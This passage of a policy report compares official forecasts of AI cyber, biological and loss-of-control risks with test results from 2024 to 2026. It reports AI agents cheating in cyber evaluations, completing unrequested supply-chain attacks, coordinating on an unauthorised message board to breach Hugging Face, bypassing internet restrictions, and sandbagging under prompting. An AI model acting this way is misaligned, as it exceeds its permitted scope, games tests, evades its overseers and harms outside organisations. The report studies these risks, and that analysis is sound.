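Both networks were small, and the models began with access to them. AISI notes that they had no active defenders or defensive software, and that models were not penalised for setting off alerts, whereas a real intruder who triggers one may lose access altogether. In July AISI also reported that models had cheated in all its cyber evaluations, which can inflate scores if testers miss it. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), published in June by DSIT (the department that houses AISI) and NCSC, acknowledges that artificial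 test settings give only a limited understanding of real-world conditions.

### "Not years, it is months"

Official language changed in June 2026, two months after Mythos Preview first finished the range. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint statement to business leaders, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They expected frontier models to exceed industry expectations and transform both attack and defence, and added: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

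This warning is much more urgent than the NCSC's forecasts but also much harder to check, because the agencies used no probability term and did not say what they expected to happen by the end of those months. A company director reading it would know to act quickly but not what kind of attack to expect.

They gave leaders conventional advice, which was to get the basics right and give their security staff enough authority and money. That month, NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) similarly told network defenders that effective security controls remained the best defence as AI uncovered more flaws.

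In October 2025, about six months before AISI published its results for Mythos Preview, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, warned that AI would become very good at revealing weaknesses and that organisations would lack the capacity to deal with them all. He called this the most under-appreciated danger. The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’* quotes him as predicting "quite a painful correction" for companies unable to use AI in their defence.

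### OpenAI's Critical designation

In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber security, the first of its models to reach that level. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, OpenAI applies the label to a model that meets either of these conditions:

- It can find and exploit zero-day flaws, for which no fix exists, at every level of severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help.
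- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against well-defended targets, given only a broad goal.

A model that meets the second condition could do roughly what the NCSC had thought unlikely before 2027, although OpenAI was judging its model's capability rather than forecasting attacks.

OpenAI based its decision on automated tests and expert assessments. An outside evaluator, Irregular, found a large improvement but also a clear limit. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding new flaws in real software and hardware:

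| Challenge level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty levels may not reflect how difficult the challenges are for models. Even so, the results of a model that solves no elite challenges and fails most of the hard ones only partly support the condition on zero-day flaws. Better evidence for the other condition came three months later.

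### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest range so far. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range, Zero Energy, as the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and the NCSC helped review the range's defences. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no planted route to the target.

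The network had three separately administered parts, for the company's general business, management and research. It had automated protection on each machine, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a dedicated computer for administrators. The models started with a standard set of hacking tools and no login details. They had to recover the stored, scrambled form of the password for the research part's main administrator account, without hints about how to get it.

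Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An infrastructure fault cut short one other GPT-6 Astra run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

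Twelve successes in a row do not prove that a model will always succeed. If *p* is its true success rate on this range, the chance of 12 straight successes is p¹². That chance falls to 2.5% when

p = 0.025^(1/12) ≈ 0.74,

so the result is compatible with a true rate as low as about 74%. This would still be far above anything seen on The Last Ones in the spring, and on a harder network.

The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a figure of "just over five hours", which is the time of the fastest run.

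AISI's caveats are substantial. The testers switched off the models' safeguards, and no people or AI systems were watching the network for intruders. They also turned off one of Windows' protections for stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. The whole network ran on the company's own premises, whereas most real organisations rely on cloud services.

A configuration mistake also helped the models. According to Help Net Security, they could disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected systems without first breaking into the internet-facing machines. In effect, the test began with the attacker already inside the network. AISI plans to test attacks starting from both outside and inside the network in the next version.

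AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", The Jakarta Post reported. That is reasonable as a claim about the models' skill, because better software tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve their performance. It does not hold for attacks on real companies, where a security team might stop the same model early.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as saying that the results did not prove that AI could "reliably compromise any hardened organization today" or that it could evade a capable security team. However, he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

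Haigh also advised organisations to assume that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. That advice covers the NCSC's own assessment of May 2025.

### Attacks with AI in Britain

The NCSC reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, but the press accounts give no total. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, says the centre had recorded "several" such incidents. Some disrupted services or gave attackers access to an organisation's systems.

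The NCSC's warning was about agentic offensive frameworks. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, these frameworks connect an AI model to ordinary hacking software so that the model can plan steps, examine the results and adapt its next attempt. A person still chooses to attack. Using a chatbot only to write a deceptive email would not fit this description, although many people would also call that attack AI-assisted.

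Companies originally used tools such as ARTEX and Cairn to test their own defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that attackers now combine them with openly available models, or buy access to commercial models from illegal resellers. The security company Infrawatch has found such tools running on 8,105 machines. This figure measures the tools' spread rather than the number of attacks, since some of those machines presumably belong to defenders.

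The attackers mostly exploited default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems. IBTimes UK reported the NCSC's view that the tools gave them no ability that ordinary attackers lacked, but changed the speed, persistence and cost of attacks. This fits the forecasts of 2024 and 2025 well, and is very different from the experiments that the Astra models carried out in Zero Energy.

There may be more of these attacks than the NCSC knows about. On 24 November it advised organisations to keep fuller logs and learn to recognise agentic attacks, which suggests that many cannot yet do so.

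The most prominent case that month was the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. The department detected it on 26 November and took several services offline. Two days later it confirmed that someone had tried to gain unauthorised access (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.’s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). Payments continued, and officials had found no evidence that personal data had been compromised.

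The evidence that AI was involved is thin. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. IBTimes UK noted that the government had not identified the tools or methods and that its view was not a completed forensic finding. The government had also not said who was responsible. Burnham may have seen secret evidence, but he also used the case to argue that people must keep control of AI.

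Two days later, The Jakarta Post included the attack among three recent "AI-assisted cyberattacks" on governments, without saying that investigators had not yet confirmed AI's role.

### What the incident counts can show

If AI were making attacks much more common, the NCSC's yearly totals might reflect it, but the published figures are inconsistent. The agency dealt with 89 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2024 and 204 in the following year, according to HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says*. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* gives only 80 for the year to August 2026.

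A fall of more than half would be remarkable, and it conflicts with what the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said during that year. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reported him saying that the rate had stayed fairly steady since October 2025. At four a week, the total would pass 80 after 20 weeks. The NCSC may have changed how it counts or classifies incidents, in which case the years are not comparable.

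In June, Horne said the NCSC had managed 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it between January and May 2026, according to Computer Weekly. None of these totals shows how many attacks used AI, so they cannot confirm or refute the forecast that AI would increase the number of attacks.

### The warning about critical infrastructure

In June 2026 Horne said that attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. In its annual review of 3 November, the NCSC said it expected AI-powered malware to feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028.

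Accounts differ on how probable it thought this was. IBTimes UK gives the term as "highly likely" (about 80% to 90%), while techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* gives it as "likely" (about 55% to 75%). A hospital deciding how much to spend on backup systems might treat a 60% chance quite differently from an 85% chance.

The official view had become more pessimistic. In May 2025 the NCSC thought it slightly less likely than not that critical systems would become more vulnerable if defences lagged. Eighteen months later it thought an actual attack more likely than not, although the two forecasts concern different events and have different end dates.

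Horne said attacks were expected to rise because AI was finding weaknesses that organisations had "tolerated for far too long", not because it had "invented new ways to attack us", according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. The article also criticises low spending on security and quotes Horne as saying that people had for decades "got away with doing tech on the cheap".

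Some people in the security industry agree that little about the threat is new. Tom Lovell of Infinity Group, a technology company, told ITPro that AI was accelerating a problem many organisations already had. The NCSC's figures support him, showing that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or exploitation of public-facing applications or of remote services.

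This is a good argument for fixing basic weaknesses first, particularly against the frameworks attackers were using in November. It is less reassuring about models like Astra. Zero Energy had many of the protections that agencies recommend, and Haigh said it might be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The models still breached it, though they had a favourable starting point and no security team to stop them. Haigh recommended continuous monitoring, fixing flaws within hours, and plans for isolating and recovering systems, all of which assume that some attacks will succeed.

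### Who was ahead, and by how much

| Date | Official judgement | Tests and developers' findings |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | More advanced uses of AI unlikely before 2025 | No model can complete an expert-level task |
| May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks unlikely to 2027 | Expert-level tasks out of reach until the previous month |
| April–May 2026 | No new NCSC forecast on AI | The Last Ones completed in 3, then 6, of 10 attempts |
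| June 2026 | "Not years, it is months" | Joint UK–US tests of Chinese models still to come |
| September 2026 | NCSC begins to see more attacks with AI agents | GPT-6 Astra classed as Critical |
| November 2026 | Ransomware attack with AI-powered malware expected by 2028 | Zero Energy still unsolved in public results |
| December 2026 | Risk analyses from 2025 probably out of date | Zero Energy solved in every completed run |

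In early 2024, the NCSC warned that AI would help attackers. No model could complete an expert-level task until more than a year later, and the NCSC's judgement of the pace was about right.

Test results moved ahead of official warnings in April 2026, when Mythos Preview took over a simulated network from start to finish. The NCSC had called fully automated advanced attacks unlikely 11 months earlier, though this network was too weak for the attack to count as advanced. Zero Energy, which was much closer to the NCSC's description, was beaten 19 months after the forecast, before 2027 began. Within two months of the April result, the Five Eyes agencies' warnings matched it in tone. The NCSC published new projections alongside its annual review in November, about seven months after that result.

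Like intelligence analysts, AISI underestimated the pace of progress. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, an article on the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, reports AISI's admission that progress in 2026 exceeded its projections, even though it kept raising them during the year. AISI had spent five months building the Zero Energy test, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

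The NCSC's 2025 judgement may yet prove correct for real attacks. The espionage campaign needed human operators, the attacks reported in November exploited simple weaknesses, and investigators have not established how AI contributed to the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The clearest exceptions are incidents in which AI agents attacked real organisations without being told to, and these raise the separate problem of loss of control.

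How soon attackers can do what models do in tests depends partly on when they can get an equally capable model without safeguards. Help Net Security quotes Haigh as saying that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the frontier by four to six months. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so on that estimate a comparable open-weight model would be available between January and March 2027. Haigh said only that this would probably happen during 2027.

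## Biological and chemical weapons: official concern and measured uplift

McCallum gave more weight to bioweapons than to any other misuse of AI, but official judgements about them are harder to compare with test results than judgements about cyber attacks. There are no known AI-assisted biological attacks, and neither MI5 nor the American intelligence agencies have published a forecast with a probability and an end date. The best evidence comes from trials of how much AI helps people with biology, but there are few of these and they quickly go out of date.

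### What officials are worried about

According to LBC, McCallum was concerned in October 2026 that AI could help unskilled attackers if models' guardrails failed and, separately, that it could generate new pathogens.

Uplift trials with novices test the concern about unskilled people fairly directly. They provide much less evidence about new pathogens, which would probably require scientific training or specialised software to create.

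American officials had raised similar concerns two years earlier. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security reported to the president on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as Biden's 2023 executive order required. It concluded that AI could lower the barriers for attackers at every level of skill and that weaknesses in American rules on biological and chemical security added to the danger, but it did not estimate the size of either effect.

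Official wording has changed little since then. In October 2026 the UK government wrote that increasingly capable AI "could lower barriers to harmful activity", again without giving a probability, in an announcement reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The American intelligence agencies did not connect AI with biological weapons in their 2026 assessment, so McCallum's remarks are among the strongest official statements on the subject.

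### From plans on paper to expert exams

RAND, an American research organisation, published one of the first uplift studies in January 2024. Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest had 36 people, working in small teams, plan a biological attack. Some teams used a chatbot and the internet, and others used only the internet. Experts scored the plans. One of the two models tested slightly raised the scores and the other slightly lowered them, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models often refused to help, so the study may have understated how much a model without safeguards could add.

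OpenAI ran a similar test that month with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, using a version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. The gains were again too small to be statistically significant. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the biologists gained 0.88 points and the students 0.25. People who already know some biology may be better at asking useful questions and spotting bad answers.

Models have since become much better at biology exams. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about laboratory problems, such as why an experiment has gone wrong. Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*. By 2026 the latest models scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

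In December 2025 AISI reported that major models could reliably write laboratory protocols for synthesising viruses and bacteria. It also found that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. The department does not say in its summary how large this effect was or how AISI measured it, and it warns that the findings come from controlled tests and do not assess real-world risk.

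### The laboratory trial

Two months later, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a less alarming result from the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with this kind of work in a real laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025.

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. An independent statistician assigned 77 of them at random to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

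The five tasks stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Participants received goals without instructions and had to work out which materials they needed. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
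| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

A P-value is the probability of a difference in AI's favour at least as large as the one observed, if AI had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its P-value is below 0.05. AI's advantage met that standard only for growing cells, and only among people who attended at least 35 sessions.

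The result for the core tasks is weak evidence because so few participants finished them. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been higher than the other group's, at 7.8% against 6.6%. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at these low rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

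Other results also suggested that AI helped. Participants with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

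### What "1.4 times" means

Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. Under the model's assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

Suppose 30 in 100 novices would complete a certain task with the internet alone. With AI, the number would be

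30 × 1.42 ≈ 43

at the central estimate, but it could be as low as 22 or as high as 79.

The interval includes both 1, meaning no effect, and gains that would worry a security official, so the trial does not establish either that AI helped or that it was useless. Hong and colleagues put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%, which a British analyst would call "highly likely". An average gain of more than 2.6 times looks improbable.

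The researchers devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is more tentative than one planned in advance. For the three core tasks, the same model gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The trial also differed from a real attempt in ways that could lead it to overstate or understate the danger. Participants had an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. They also did the tasks separately, whereas an attacker would have to combine them. However, participants had only eight weeks and could not ask another person for help, while a determined group might have years and a friend with some training.

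### Were novices unskilled or badly advised?

The models in the trial are now well over a year old, and GPT-5 was available only for the trial's last two weeks. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. Models from 2026 did better. RAND carried out the analysis jointly with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that developed the Virology Capabilities Test.

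The trial's low success rates may partly reflect bad advice from the model, as well as novices' lack of the practical skill to use good advice. If so, a better model could raise their chances even if they became no more skilful. But nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect when novices worked only on computers. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert results.

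That multiple makes the novices sound more capable than they were. According to *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, accuracy was about 5% without AI and 17% with it. That is a ratio of about 3.4, so the published figure presumably includes a statistical adjustment. The comparison with experts may also be unfair, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The study had 57 participants, and 10 of them did all the written and multiple-choice tests.

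The novices often did worse than the models did alone, so they were not getting the best answers the models could give. A person with more practice using AI might gain more than either trial suggests. But in a post published by METR (2026), a co-author of the laboratory trial said the team ran it because success on biology tests did not show whether a novice could do the practical work.

Even the newest models are unreliable at planning experiments. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave models the records from 20 points in real research projects and asked them what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The models often did better after a one-sentence hint, which suggests that they had the knowledge but did not apply it. An experienced scientist could supply such a hint, but a novice probably could not. The benchmark is small,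 though, and each model attempted each task only once.

### Experts and new pathogens

There is less evidence on people with scientific training, although they are the most likely to create something new. In a 2026 Anthropic trial of 33 biologists with doctorates, those using AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on tasks that included planning for catastrophic biological scenarios, compared with 0.37 for those using only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but the assessors did not consider even the best plans fully viable. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of whether AI helps experts.

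Another possible route is biological design tools, which are programs that help scientists design proteins or genomes. Many are AI models trained on biological data instead of ordinary text. The tools usually take expertise to use. If an AI agent could operate them, unskilled people might be able to attempt work that now needs a specialist, combining McCallum's two concerns.

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND study by Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), tested seven models on the early stages of such work. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool performed a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. The models could operate two of the tools, though most did so inconsistently. Models that users can reach only through a developer's service often refused, especially when a task involved viruses. Those refusals provide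 some protection against McCallum's scenario only while the safeguards work.

Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced in August that 16 genomes designed with AI had produced new, working viruses that infect bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. This makes an AI-designed pathogen more plausible, but these viruses do not infect people, and trained scientists made them in a proper laboratory.

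None of these trials covered chemical weapons. AISI's tests do cover chemistry, but the public evidence on how much AI would help someone make a chemical weapon is much weaker than the evidence on biology.

### When developers add safeguards

Developers' thresholds for adding safeguards do not require proof of danger. OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry applies to a model that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Its "Critical" level applies to a model that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat.

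Anthropic makes a similar distinction. Its CB-1 threshold covers the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers new weapons that could cause far greater damage than past catastrophes. Both companies' thresholds roughly match McCallum's two concerns.

Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background make biological weapons. "Cannot rule out" is a much lower standard of evidence than "likely", and a company could reach that conclusion after a small trial or a high exam score. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues would not have been enough to reverse the companies' decisions, since it could not rule out a sizeable effect either. The researchers also warned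 against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

The effect of these precautions is less certain. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards. The models dated from 2025, and developers have since added stricter controls. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now vet users who want access to advanced biological capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Vetting lets developers refuse more requests from the general public without cutting off legitimate researchers.

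### The case for acting before there is an attack

A danger can deserve high priority even if it is unlikely, provided that the harm would be great enough. Suppose ten groups try to make a biological weapon over a decade, and each has a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is

10 × 0.01 = 0.1.

If AI makes each group 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the number rises to 0.142. If one success would kill 100,000 people, the expected number of deaths rises by

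0.042 × 100,000 = 4,200.

On these assumptions, a modest increase in a small risk would justify considerable spending. But only the 1.42 figure comes from a trial, and it describes novices doing single laboratory tasks. The other figures are invented, and changing any of them could make the danger look trivial or enormous.

The number of groups that try may matter more than the uplift. If AI also persuaded ten more groups to make an attempt, the expected number of successes would double again, to 0.284. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has a similar worry. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes his argument that AI could give intelligence to "malicious (but otherwise average) people", and that one of them would eventually use it to kill millions.

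David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that terrorism is rare because most people do not want to commit it. Those who do, he said, seldom have the expertise and resources to make a biological weapon. On this view, better advice from AI would remove only one of several obstacles, and most people would still have no wish to carry out an attack.

There is some evidence of intent. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people with sarin, a nerve agent, on Tokyo's trains in 1995. It had also tried to make biological weapons but failed, despite having money and trained scientists. The Irish Times reported that University of Cambridge researchers had found that militants of the Nigerian group Boko Haram used several AI models for combat operations and to design explosive devices. This shows a willingness to seek AI's help with weapons, but not an interest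 in biological weapons, which are much harder to make than explosives.

Scientists disagree about how much the need for practical skill protects against misuse. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) counters arguments like his by saying that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site trial gives both sides some support. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be much harder for them, but hardly anyone in either group completed the whole sequence.

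Getting hold of materials is a separate obstacle, which governments can strengthen whatever AI companies do. The United States recently imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA to deter bioterrorism, according to a news round-up by Homeland Security News Wire.

Forecasts of an imminent attack go well beyond this evidence. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a co-author of the computer-based trial, told The Irish Times in September 2026 that there could be a "real societal-scale bioweapon incident in the next year". No published trial shows that novices with AI could carry out such an attack. *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, points out that there is also no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own initiative.

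The case for precaution is strongest for measures that would be worth having even if AI added little to the risk. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab mostly fits this description. Its first projects aim to detect biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster, both of which would also help in a natural epidemic. The lab has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, largely as computing and access to their models.

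Restricting what models say about biology also hinders legitimate research, so it is harder to justify on weak evidence. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind told The Irish Times that the information used to create a bioweapon is also used to create an antidote or a vaccine. Repeating the Active Site trial with current models and more participants would help developers decide how much they are willing to hinder that research.

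## Loss of control: how it entered official assessments

Most official warnings about AI concern people who might use it to attack someone. But loss of control can cause harm without anyone intending it, which makes it awkward to assess for analysts who judge threats by capability, intent and opportunity. In Britain, it received a few cautious sentences in official documents in 2025 and was the main subject of a letter to the Prime Minister in November 2026.

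### A danger without an adversary

Analysts assessing a hostile group normally start with its members, leaders and record, but an AI agent has no stable equivalent of these. Its developer may run thousands of copies of the model at once, each with different instructions and tools, and replace them all with a new version a few months later. The old version's behaviour may be a poor guide to the new one's.

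Opportunity also arises differently. A terrorist has to find a way to reach a target, whereas the people who deploy an AI agent give it much of its access, through passwords, network connections and permission to run code. Analysts therefore need to know what private companies let their agents do, and intelligence services have little practice at collecting that information.

In place of intent, testers measure propensity as a rate, such as the share of runs in which a model does something nobody authorised. Even a tiny rate matters if the model runs often enough. If each run has an independent chance *p* of a serious unauthorised action, the chance of at least one in *n* runs is

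1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each run, the chance of it occurring at least once in a million runs is about 63%. A tester who ran the same model 500 times would have only a 0.05% chance of seeing it. These figures are calculated as if runs were independent, but real runs are less so, because copies of one model share its flaws and may influence one another.

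### Cautious language in 2025

In a 2025 letter about AISI's work, Peter Kyle, then Britain's science and technology secretary, cited that year's edition of the *International AI Safety Report* and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious actors. He said that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks but that Britain must not ignore them. A House of Lords Library briefing noted that experts had identified theoretical routes to loss of control, but that its likelihood and impact were uncertain.

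In a speech that October, McCallum added loss of control to MI5's public account of threats, though as a future risk. A month later, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that it was often uncertain how well current safeguards prevented harm, and that their effectiveness varied over time and between uses.

None of these statements gave a probability or described a particular chain of events. They showed that officials considered the danger plausible, but an analyst would need much more than that to rank it against terrorism or espionage.

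### What AISI measured

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers tests of skills that a model would need to evade human control. One is self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers without human help. On simplified versions of the necessary tasks, models' success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

AISI still thought a model was unlikely to succeed in the real world. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that AISI also had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves. Some models deliberately underperformed in tests, but only when testers prompted them to. The results therefore showed that models were becoming more capable of such behaviour, but did not show a matching tendency to engage in it.

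A simple calculation suggests why success on separate tasks can exaggerate the danger. If self-replication took five steps and a model had a 60% chance at each, its chance of completing all five would be

0.6^5 ≈ 8%.

This protection could disappear quickly. If the model had a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, its chance of completing them all would be 59%. Both calculations assume that the steps are independent and that the model cannot try again after a failure.

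In August 2026, AISI recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs in which agents had access to the live internet (about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 14%). The behaviour recurred across runs, but the count does not measure how serious each action was.

The other result, in September, came from a simulation in which AISI tested whether a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra would go beyond its assignment. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. A supply-chain attack compromises a product, such as shared software, to reach the people who use it.

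A completed attack requires skill as well as willingness, so Astra was not necessarily over four times as willing to break the rules. Suppose both models attempted the attack in 30% of runs. If GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%, they would complete the attack in about 6% and 29% of runs, close to what AISI found. To separate the effects of skill and willingness, testers would need to count failed attempts.

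AISI had also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which might have stopped some of the attacks in the public version. The result is still worrying for a government, because the developer's own staff may use a less restricted model than customers do.

### The Hugging Face breach

By then, OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers, suffered an intrusion between 11 and 13 July 2026 and disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability at the time.

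METR investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

A conventional investigation would probably have started by wrongly suspecting spies or criminals, because the intrusion was into a company that supplies much of the AI industry. An analyst would have asked which of them stood to gain, but no such group had a motive, and the AI agents' apparent aim made sense only to someone who knew about the test.

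The breach does not meet the full definition of loss of control, because OpenAI contained the agents once it had identified them. But OpenAI did not work out that its own systems were behind the attack until four days after the victim disclosed it, and human oversight is of limited use when the people responsible do not know there is anything to stop.

### Misconfigured tests

Sceptics can read such incidents as accidents in badly designed tests. The agents at OpenAI were in an exercise that rewarded hacking, and the barriers around them failed. In a similar case, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations it described as misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On this reading, a model that attacks a real network because its testers failed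 to seal off the simulated one has no desire to escape, and the remedy is to build better test environments.

This explains how the agents reached real systems, but it explains what they did next less well. Nobody had told OpenAI's agents to set up a message board or attack Hugging Face. In a later incident, in September, an OpenAI agent got round an existing restriction on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot during training, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

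Bad configurations also occur outside tests, and they helped the attackers that the NCSC described in November. If leading AI developers cannot reliably confine their own agents, a hospital or a local council is unlikely to do better.

The sceptics are probably right about motive, since the incidents offer little evidence that models want to escape or would resist shutdown. But a model could cause serious harm without wanting either, by pursuing an ordinary goal through unapproved means and with access nobody meant to give it.

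### Parliament takes up the subject

On 4 September the chair of a parliamentary committee wrote to the AI minister about the Hugging Face breach, in a letter published by UK Parliament. The chair asked how the government had assessed the breach, what developers had to report after such incidents, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

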